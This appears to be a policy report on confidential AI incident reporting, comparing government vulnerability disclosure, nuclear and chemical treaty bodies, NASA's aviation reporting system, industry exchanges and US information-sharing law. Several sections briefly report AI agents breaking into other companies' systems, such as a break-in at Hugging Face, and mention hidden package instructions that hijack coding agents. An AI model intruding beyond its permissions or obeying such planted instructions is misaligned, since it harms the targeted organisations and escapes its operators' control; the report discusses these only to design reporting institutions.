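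Roughly, a government gains from keeping a flaw secret if V > qH, where V is the flaw's intelligence value, q is the chance that someone else finds or steals it before it is fixed, and H is the resulting harm to the country. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the flaw each year, q is 41% over five years; at 50% a year, it is 97%. AI tools that find flaws quickly raise q, which strengthens the case for disclosure, but they also let an agency replace the flaws it discloses.

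The government can misjudge q. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

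The inequality leaves out most harm to foreigners, so foreign companies have little reason to trust the result. Soghoian (2026), in *The Internet Needs New Locks. Don't Let NSA Pick Them*, accuses the NSA of a long history of keeping quiet about security weaknesses and planting some of its own. Soghoian is a critic of the agency, but even a contributor who accepts only part of the charge has reason to worry. If a body shares its reports with a codebreaking agency, a company cannot tell whether the agency will help fix a flaw or exploit it.

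### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its model Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without endangering anyone.

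That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were also talking privately to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

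While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how prompt they were.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA then asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause such research (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's reportedly almost stopped in November. The NSA has disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow the research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

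The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

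On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms. He said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This is how a recipient behaves under originator control, where it can vouch for the information but leaves the supplier to explain it.

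EU governments had less information. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), published on 4 December by the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az and relaying a Politico report, said they worried that Washington was not telling them everything. It also said their officials had to calm the public without reliable information. The next day Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses, but they did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods.

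By then clues were already getting out, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects them. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods behind secure websites, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, compared the methods on the NSA's list and inferred that common elliptic curves could be attacked without a quantum computer. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

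A neutral international body could have given every government the same short statement at the same time, covering which systems to replace, how urgently, and how sure the reviewers were. It could also have had more credibility abroad. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their systems. The body could also have compared the two companies' findings. If both companies had found the same weakness independently, others would probably find it soon too, but the companies didn't say in their statement whether they had.

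The danger is that more people would have known the method, and a leak would have mattered for years. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but Britain's deadline for moving even its highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography is the end of 2030. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption wouldn't protect those. But the secret is not perfectly safe where it is. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

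It would probably have been best to tell the body the conclusion but not the attack itself. A few cryptographers could have examined the method at the companies' offices and reported only their conclusion. Something similar happened that week with a separate Anthropic result about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Before publishing it on 30 November, the company showed the work to the US government and to an outside panel of cryptographers, who concluded that it did not threaten cryptography in use.

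American rules might soon prevent even that. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work and a "first look" for itself at significant findings. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. If they did, a body with an international staff would learn of such a flaw only when the NSA allowed it.

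### Two treaty bodies that hold state secrets

Governments already give secrets to international organisations. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years, and since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has checked that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. The table compares the two organisations' main rules.

| Rule | IAEA | OPCW |
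|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Nuclear material in peaceful use, every change in the stock, and the design of nuclear plants; under an additional protocol, also uranium mines and related research | Chemical weapons and the plants that made them; each year, industrial work with listed chemicals above set amounts |
| Classification | The agency treats inspection data as confidential and restricts the most sensitive further | The supplying state chooses Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected |
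| Who may see it | Staff who need it; the governing board gets what it needs to judge compliance | Staff who need it; other member states routinely receive declarations |
| How staff are bound | A duty of secrecy; states may reject individual inspectors | A secrecy agreement that lasts five years after the job ends; a state gets 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to its secrets |
| After a breach | Internal investigation and discipline | The director-general investigates, and may discipline staff or lift their legal immunity; a special commission can settle disputes with states |

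The IAEA protects secrets mostly by withholding them from other states. Its inspectors see the detailed accounts, and the rest of the world sees only the agency's conclusion about whether nuclear material is missing. Under the standard agreement, a state may also keep especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises and have the agency read them there. The OPCW lets members see more of each other's declarations, because each wants to check that the others are disarming.

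In an OPCW challenge inspection, which one member can request against another, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. An inspector can therefore learn that a factory makes no nerve agent without learning what it does make. An AI tester could similarly check whether a model exceeds a dangerous threshold without receiving the model.

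These rules have not stopped leaks. Confidential IAEA reports to its board routinely reach journalists within hours. In 2012 hackers published contact details of experts who had worked with the agency, taken from an old server. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of exposing its nuclear scientists, several of whom were assassinated between 2010 and 2012. Nobody has publicly shown that the killers got the names from the agency, but the accusation still damages trust in it. Iranian politicians cited distrust of the agency when parliament voted to suspend cooperation in June 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on the country's nuclear sites.

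The OPCW's most damaging leak came from inside the organisation. In 2019, leaked internal documents about a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, showed that some staff disputed the official findings. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, but they no longer worked there, so the organisation could do little to punish them. Their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. Keeping internal disagreement secret gives leakers a respectable motive, so an AI information body should have a way to publish dissenting views.

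Spies target such organisations as well. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi.

States also bypass a treaty body when they value surprise more than its help. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in September 2007, and the United States gave the IAEA its intelligence about the site only in April 2008. The agency's director general complained that the IAEA should have received it sooner. The agency already had decades of experience handling confidential information, but no rule required states to share their intelligence.

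### How far the comparison goes

Companies hold most of the information that an AI information body needs, and a government can't declare what it doesn't know. A treaty is still possible, since chemical companies report to national authorities, which pass the data to the OPCW. But a government would first need a law that compels AI companies to report to it. A few developers would supply most of the material, so even a declaration that doesn't name a company might be easy to trace to one.

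AI information is also much easier to copy. The IAEA looks for missing plutonium by checking for gaps in a state's stock. A similar check can't show that nobody has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because copying them leaves the owner's copy untouched.

The IAEA also has an agreed measure of danger. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and the number of operations doesn't measure how serious an incident is.

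My biggest worry about the analogy with nuclear inspection is that an AI body often has to understand an attack before it can warn anyone about it, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a bomb.

Having inspectors read material on the owner's premises, as the IAEA does with plant designs, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because they will still remember some of what they read.

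### What the institute network and the UN panel can receive

Two international AI bodies already exist, but neither is set up to hold secrets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests. The first joint test used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, so members had little to keep secret.

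The network isn't based on a treaty and appears to have no common classification system or penalty for a breach. Each institute holds information under its own country's laws and its own agreements with developers. If a developer gives the British institute a confidential test result, the institute needs permission from the developer, and perhaps from other parts of the British government, before sharing it with other members. Members can therefore exchange methods and general lessons easily, but sensitive findings have to be shared between pairs of governments that already trust each other.

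The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that summarises existing research without recommending particular policies. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI and can't compel companies or governments to give it anything. It could be sent confidential material, but would struggle to use evidence that readers of a public report couldn't check. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

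## Who runs the body and who controls it

Somebody has to employ an information body's staff, pay for their work and decide what they may do with a report. American aviation first had a regulator run its reporting system, then switched within a year to a research agency, which has run it for half a century.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other pilots.

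The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, launched a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the FAA quickly recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to take over. NASA does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines or pilots, and it wanted the reports for its own studies of human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

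A pilot who strays into restricted airspace can report it to NASA on a form, online or on paper. The pilot's name and contact details go on an identification strip at the top. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report.

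The pilot gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report, NASA will not hand it over, and a federal regulation forbids the FAA to use it for enforcement. But the FAA may still learn of the violation from somebody else, such as an air traffic controller. In that case it can put the violation on record, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

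- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove, usually with the returned strip, that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

In the reporting condition, NASA's custody of the report lowers p, and the waiver of penalties raises B. The pilot gets the waiver in return for half an hour's work, and it is valuable even if nobody else ever reads the report.

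The exclusions matter for AI. NASA sends reports of crimes, with names included, to the Justice Department and the FAA. It sends reports of accidents, also with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. An AI body with the same rules might have had to forward OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in to prosecutors, since an intrusion into another company's servers can be a crime. ASRS is mainly for near misses and honest mistakes, and a similar system for AI would have given OpenAI little protection.

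NASA cannot correct the reported hazards itself, so it sends alerts to those with the power to do so. It had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed stretch of pavement for one in use. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, research studies and a searchable database of anonymised reports. It says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

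ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. The yearly totals below come from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,100 | 92,228 | 91,970 | 94,302 | 99,010 | 107,879 | 65,656 | 85,541 | 95,509 | 106,087 |

NASA had handled more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In 2021, when the total was roughly 1.8 million, the FAA stated that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is not a disinterested source, but pilots would probably have stopped filing if NASA had exposed many of them. A body that receives reports from a handful of AI developers will never build a record that large.

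### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The yearly totals are not a reliable measure of safety, because they also depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, mostly because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. If pilots report 20% of 1,000 near misses one year and 30% of 800 the next, the number of reports rises from 200 to 240 even though the number of near misses has fallen by a fifth.

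The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concluded that voluntary reports cannot provide statistically valid measures of aviation safety, because people choose whether to file them. It added that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of lesser incidents predict changes in the fatal accident rate.

A single report can also be wrong. NASA does not verify reports, and the FAA warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Some pilots may also file mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. None of this matters much if the purpose is to find hazards, since one pilot's complaint about a confusing chart is reason enough to check the chart. But a government that used an AI body's reports to rank developers by safety would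 mostly be ranking them by how candid they were, and the developers would soon report less.

### Why the aviation model has not always travelled

The US railway regulator copied ASRS and hired NASA to run the new system. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA was as neutral as it had been in aviation, so neutrality cannot be the whole explanation for ASRS's success. One difference is that a pilot can file a report without asking the airline, whereas the railway system depends on companies agreeing to take part. A body that needs AI developers to join will face the same problem.

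The railway case comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, which covers nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators generally ran the compulsory systems, which exist to hold companies to account, while agencies without regulatory powers tended to run systems meant for learning, which rarely punish anyone. Few systems tried to do both, because a company that expects a fine won't volunteer the details that other companies could learn from.

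They also found a less obvious reason to keep a regulator out of the learning system. A regulator may not want many reports, because a long list of failures suggests that it has been doing its job badly, while a research agency has less to lose from such a list.

Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their models can cause harm in almost any industry, whereas aviation incidents stay within aviation. Labour unions helped to build trust in several aviation programmes, but AI developers have almost no unions. These are good reasons for caution, but their study covers only American systems and leaves out security incidents, in which an outsider attacks the AI system. Companies already share information about cyberattacks, so reporting of security incidents may be easier to start than the study's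 conclusions imply.

### What independence consists of

A body's independence has six parts.

**Separation from enforcement** requires an operator that can't punish contributors and a rule against passing their reports to anyone who can, and ASRS has both.

**Funding** should not depend on anyone whom a finding might embarrass. Pilots can't cut ASRS's budget, but the FAA pays for most of it, and NASA's reports sometimes criticise the FAA's charts and procedures. When NASA asked for public comments on ASRS in 2025, some pilots feared cuts, but Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, relayed an assurance that the review was routine. UNESCO did lose funding in 2011, when the United States stopped paying its dues, about 22% of the agency's budget, after the other members admitted Palestine.

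Suppose an AI body costs $15 million a year, within the range that Croxton and colleagues estimated for their hub, and six developers share the bill equally. A developer that dislikes a finding can threaten to withhold its $2.5 million. An endowment would remove the threat, but at a 4% annual payout it would need $375 million. It would be cheaper to make each developer pay five years' fees in advance, or to have a legislature impose a levy that developers owe whether or not they like the body's work.

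Board seats matter less than the number of votes needed for a decision. If a board has n members and needs q votes to act, any n − q + 1 members can block a decision. On a board of 12 that needs eight votes to issue a warning, five company representatives can stop one. A sensible charter would therefore set different thresholds for different decisions, with a bare majority to issue a warning and a large majority that includes most contributors to weaken confidentiality.

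Users of ASRS advise on how it is run but have no vote. Its advisory committee includes pilots' and controllers' organisations and meets twice a year. NASA consults the committee before changing a policy, and credits its early members with persuading their unions to support the system.

**Staff conflicts of interest** are harder to avoid in AI than in aviation. ASRS employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can judge a report without a financial interest in it. The people best able to judge a report from a frontier developer have often worked for that developer or a rival, and may still own shares in it. At the least, analysts should sell those shares, not handle reports about recent employers, and wait about a year before taking a job with a contributor. These rules may leave a small body with nobody to read some reports, so it would need a few specialists from universities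 or government laboratories.

**A limit on changes of purpose** protects contributors from decisions by later managers. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A foreign company that had shared test results with the old institute might not have shared them with the new one. A charter can't stop a legislature from changing the body's purpose, but it can limit the new purpose to reports received after the change and require the body to delete or return older reports if their contributors object.

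Governments can also remove the people in charge. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese hackers' break-ins at American telephone companies.

**Outside audit** lets contributors check that the other rules work. An auditor can check who opened the reports, whether anyone copied them and whether staff deleted names on time, all without reading the reports. This checking has to be continuous. At ASRS, for example, NASA destroys the original reports, so an auditor who arrives ten years later has little left to examine.

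### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The frontier developers already have their own information exchange. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the agreement took about a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers. The Forum had started with the easier task of briefing researchers at other firms on findings that a member was publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

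The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A firm that receives information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it may test its own model for a reported flaw, improve its monitoring, or create training data to close a known safety gap. It may not use the information to build a better product or win customers.

That use limit is sensible but hard to enforce. An engineer who reads how a rival's model learned to find software flaws may later recognise a promising training method without remembering where the idea came from. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it does not appear to have announced any outside audit of how members use what they receive.

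With only six members, the exchange may suffer less from free-riding than a larger one would. In the earlier example, where sharing cost a firm $3 million and saved its rival $5 million, silence paid. Now suppose the firms meet repeatedly, and each stops sharing for good once the other has cheated. A cheat gains $5 million once and nothing afterwards, while an honest firm keeps gaining $2 million a round. If δ is the value a firm puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now, honesty pays when

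2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. Companies that expect to deal with one another for years could easily meet that condition. But the threat works only if the others notice the cheating, and a firm that conceals a near miss looks just like a firm that hasn't had one.

The only accounts of the exchange's results come from the Frontier Model Forum itself. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum had used the exchange to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

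All of this is plausible, but the Forum gave no figures for how many warnings its members exchanged or how many flaws they fixed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable with six well-known companies, because even a vague example might reveal whose model was at fault. But a yearly total would reveal very little. NASA publishes monthly counts of the reports it gets from each profession.

In May 2026 the exchange was also still a pilot limited to the six members, although the Forum planned to extend it to other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. A smaller developer whose model has the same flaw as a member's would have to learn about it some other way.

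### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be much broader. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations formed a week earlier. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By then the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, which also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

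Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a proposal under which members would agree to report any case in which an AI system gets into somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, such as prompts and records of what the agent did. The first confidential report would be due within four business days, and a public account would follow where appropriate. A company could not excuse itself by saying it had believed the target was a simulation.

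The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". That might reassure a company that fears its regulator, or a foreign company that fears the American government, but it also means that no one with a public mandate would have a vote. An observing agency could still use what it hears, so SAFE would need a rule about which reports observers may see.

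SAFE resembles ASRS less than its supporters suggest. Pilots choose whether to file with NASA, while SAFE's members would accept a duty to report. SAFE is also largely about events in which an AI system has already broken into something, which are closer to the accidents that NASA's protections exclude. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder, but in aviation, flight recorders are used mostly by the NTSB and the airlines. SAFE would therefore be closer to an accident investigator, without the NTSB's legal powers. It would also have no formal safe harbour, so a member that handed over detailed evidence of its own failure would be relying on goodwill.

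In September, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) still described SAFE as a proposal. The alliance's website listed SAFE as open for comment that month, and it appears not to have launched since.

### Comparing five operators

The table compares five possible operators on the six parts of independence. It describes what is typical of each operator, and a good charter could improve on most of the entries.

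| | Regulator | Non-regulating public agency | Industry body | Open foundation | International organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The FAA's 1975 programme | NASA's ASRS | Frontier Model Forum exchange | SAFE, as proposed | IAEA |
| Separation from enforcement | None | Strong, if the law forbids passing reports on | Strong | Strong, but observers need limits | Fairly strong, though member states may act on findings |
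| Who can cut the money | The legislature | The legislature, or the agency that pays | Any large member | Large sponsors | Member states, especially the richest |
| Who decides | Officials | Officials, with advice from users | Member companies | Members, under the charter | Governments |
| Main staff conflict | Officials may want jobs in the industry | The same, but with less power to trade on | Staff work for the companies they assess | Many participants work for member companies | Governments press for their own nationals |
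| Who can change the purpose | The legislature or new leaders | The same | Members | The foundation or its members | Member states, usually slowly |
| Outside audit | Government auditors and courts | Government auditors | If members agree | If the charter requires it | An external auditor whom members appoint |

A regulator is the best choice for compulsory reports but the worst for candid ones. An industry body has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Companies will tell it things they wouldn't tell an official, but outsiders have little reason to believe its conclusions. A non-regulating agency does reasonably well on every row except funding and changes of purpose, because a new government can undo years of work.

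An international organisation would be better suited to receiving the lessons from incidents than the raw reports. The IAEA runs an incident reporting system for nuclear plants, and Wei and Heim note that countries generally need a national system before they can join. National bodies filter the reports they receive and pass on only what other countries can use. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to trust one body in its own country, and the international organisation would hold fewer secrets.

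American aviation also offers a middle option between a public agency and a private one. The FAA keeps a large collection of safety data at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. For AI, such a non-profit could pay specialists more than the civil service does while having no AI products to sell. But a government that dislikes its findings can decline to renew its contract. A ten-year contract that the government can end only for stated reasons would reduce that risk.

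### Who decides what counts as an incident

Whoever runs the body usually decides which events people should report, and companies have a record of using definitions to their advantage. Wei and Heim found that when American car safety rules were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that their defects were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for those same defects. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

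In CircleID, Accascina makes a broader version of this objection to SAFE. SAFE's categories would shape what everyone later counts as an AI incident, yet the draft gives no role to a public intermediary like NASA. Accascina compares this with the management of internet names. The US government set up a process led by the private sector in 1998, and arguments about international legitimacy lasted until 2016.

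SAFE's definition is fairly strict and would have covered the break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it is less self-serving than this objection implies. But neither company was among the five lead drafters. Those drafters included Hugging Face, the victim of the largest break-in, and CrowdStrike and Cisco, which sell protection against hackers. A definition centred on AI agents breaking into other companies' systems suits these firms well. It applies less clearly to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, or to a model that can help design a pathogen but hasn't yet done so. The drafters need not have been dishonest, since companies naturally start with the harms they know best.

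Defenders of company-led bodies reply that public bodies are slower, know less about AI and get less cooperation. They are partly right about speed. The first SAFE draft took a week, while the AI-ISAC still had no launch date six months after the US government announced it. But the FAA had its first programme running five months after the TWA crash, so public bodies can move quickly under enough pressure.

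The point about expertise is stronger, because a definition written by people who have never run an AI agent may be impossible to apply. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably asks that those who must report help write it. Public definitions can also be too narrow. California requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI research organisation GovAI.

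An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE and that companies wanted to share information. But Nvidia helped write the proposal, and a company gives up little by supporting an exchange before it has anything embarrassing to report.

Public bodies can also come to serve the companies they deal with, which political scientists call capture. Wei and Heim warn that a relationship as close as the FAA's with airlines, which helped its voluntary programmes, could lead to capture in AI. The FAA's history supports the warning. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much of its safety work to Boeing employees. Part of the problem was that the FAA depended on Boeing's expertise, and an AI body would depend even more on a few developers.

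It would probably be best for different people to define incidents and analyse the reports. A panel drawn mostly from outside the AI companies could decide what counts as an incident, after hearing from developers in public, and review the definition every year. Specialists, including some from industry, could then analyse the reports under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Developers could still help make the definition workable, but they could not exclude events that embarrass them. Accascina suggests a similar role for public-interest institutions, which would help shape the categories without a veto or access to confidential reports. They would need to join before the pilot begins, because by its end members will have built their software and habits around the first set of categories.

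## Legal protection for those who share

A court can order an information body to break a promise of secrecy, even one written into its charter. In 2001 Boston College began recording interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, who were told that nobody would hear the tapes until they died. Ten years later, American prosecutors demanded some of the tapes on behalf of the British police, who were investigating a murder from 1972. The college fought the demand in court but still had to hand over several interviews.

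A body inside a government is also subject to public-records law. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for its files. The agency can withhold confidential business information, which a 2019 Supreme Court decision made easier, but the requester can sue and force the agency to defend its refusal.

Officials can also change the rules. In a notice dated 10 March and scheduled for publication on 13 March, the US Department of Homeland Security abolished several advisory committees, effective 7 March (DHS, 2025). Companies that relied on one of those committees for legal protection lost it before they could read the decision.

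All of this raises p in the reporting condition, the added chance that somebody exposes the report or uses it against the company. Suppose p is 5%, with 4.5 points from courts and regulators and 0.5 from leaks and break-ins. A law that kept the report away from courts and regulators would cut p to 0.5%, which was low enough for the company to report in the earlier example.

### Five protections

A statute can offer a contributor five protections, and many statutes offer only some of them.

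| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | A journalist or rival getting the report from a government file | Leaks, court orders and sharing between agencies |
| Privilege | Anyone demanding the report in a lawsuit or using it as evidence | The lawsuit itself, and evidence from other sources |
| Limit on regulatory use | A regulator basing a penalty on the report | A penalty based on other evidence; new rules for the whole industry |
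| Antitrust protection | An authority or a rival treating the exchange as collusion | Talk about prices, release dates and other commercial plans |
| Preservation of trade-secret status | A rival arguing that the owner gave up the secret by sharing it | Theft, and rivals who work out the secret for themselves |

The limit on regulatory use is probably the hardest to enforce, because an official who has read a report can't forget it. The official could open an inquiry, ask for the same logs and fine the company based on them. The company would struggle to prove that the report prompted the inquiry. It is safer to keep the report away from the regulator altogether, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

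A statute can protect trade secrets in ways that an official's assurance alone may not, as the 1984 Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* shows. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides for many years. The court held that if the agency disclosed the data, the government might owe Monsanto compensation, but only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality.

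### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main American law on sharing information about cyberattacks provides four of the five protections. It does not create a privilege against use in lawsuits, but it preserves any privilege a document already had.

Suppose an AI developer finds that a popular software package contains hidden instructions that let attackers take over coding agents. The developer wants to warn others under the 2015 Act, which is codified in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code.

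The developer first has to check that the Act covers what it wants to share. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security flaw, a way of defeating a security control or the harm from an incident. It also covers defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks the package. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) says that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside the Act, but indicators extracted from the drive would qualify. The same limit applies to network logs shared in bulk. A developer should therefore send only the relevant lines of an agent's transcript.

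Next, the developer has to remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and protect it from unauthorised access.

It then chooses a recipient and a channel, and its protection depends on that choice.

| Route | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing | The Act's other protections |
|---|---|---|
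| To another company, or to a private ISAC | Yes | Yes, where relevant |
| To DHS, through its automated feed, web form or email | Yes | Yes |
| To the company's own federal regulator, about a cyber threat | Yes | Yes |
| Directly to another federal agency, as a first report | No | Yes |
| To a foreign government | No | No |

A private American information body would be in the first row. A hub inside NIST, which Croxton and colleagues preferred, would be in the fourth, and forwarding each report to DHS at once wouldn't help. However, the U.S. Code lets the President open a second channel at one of several departments, including Commerce, which contains NIST, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The President may not choose the Defense Department or the NSA.

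The Act's definition of a permitted recipient excludes foreign powers (last row), which is a problem for international cooperation. A developer that warned the British AI Security Institute would get no protection from the Act, and an international body controlled by governments would probably be excluded too. The Act doesn't make sharing with these bodies illegal, but the developer would have to rely on other laws for protection.

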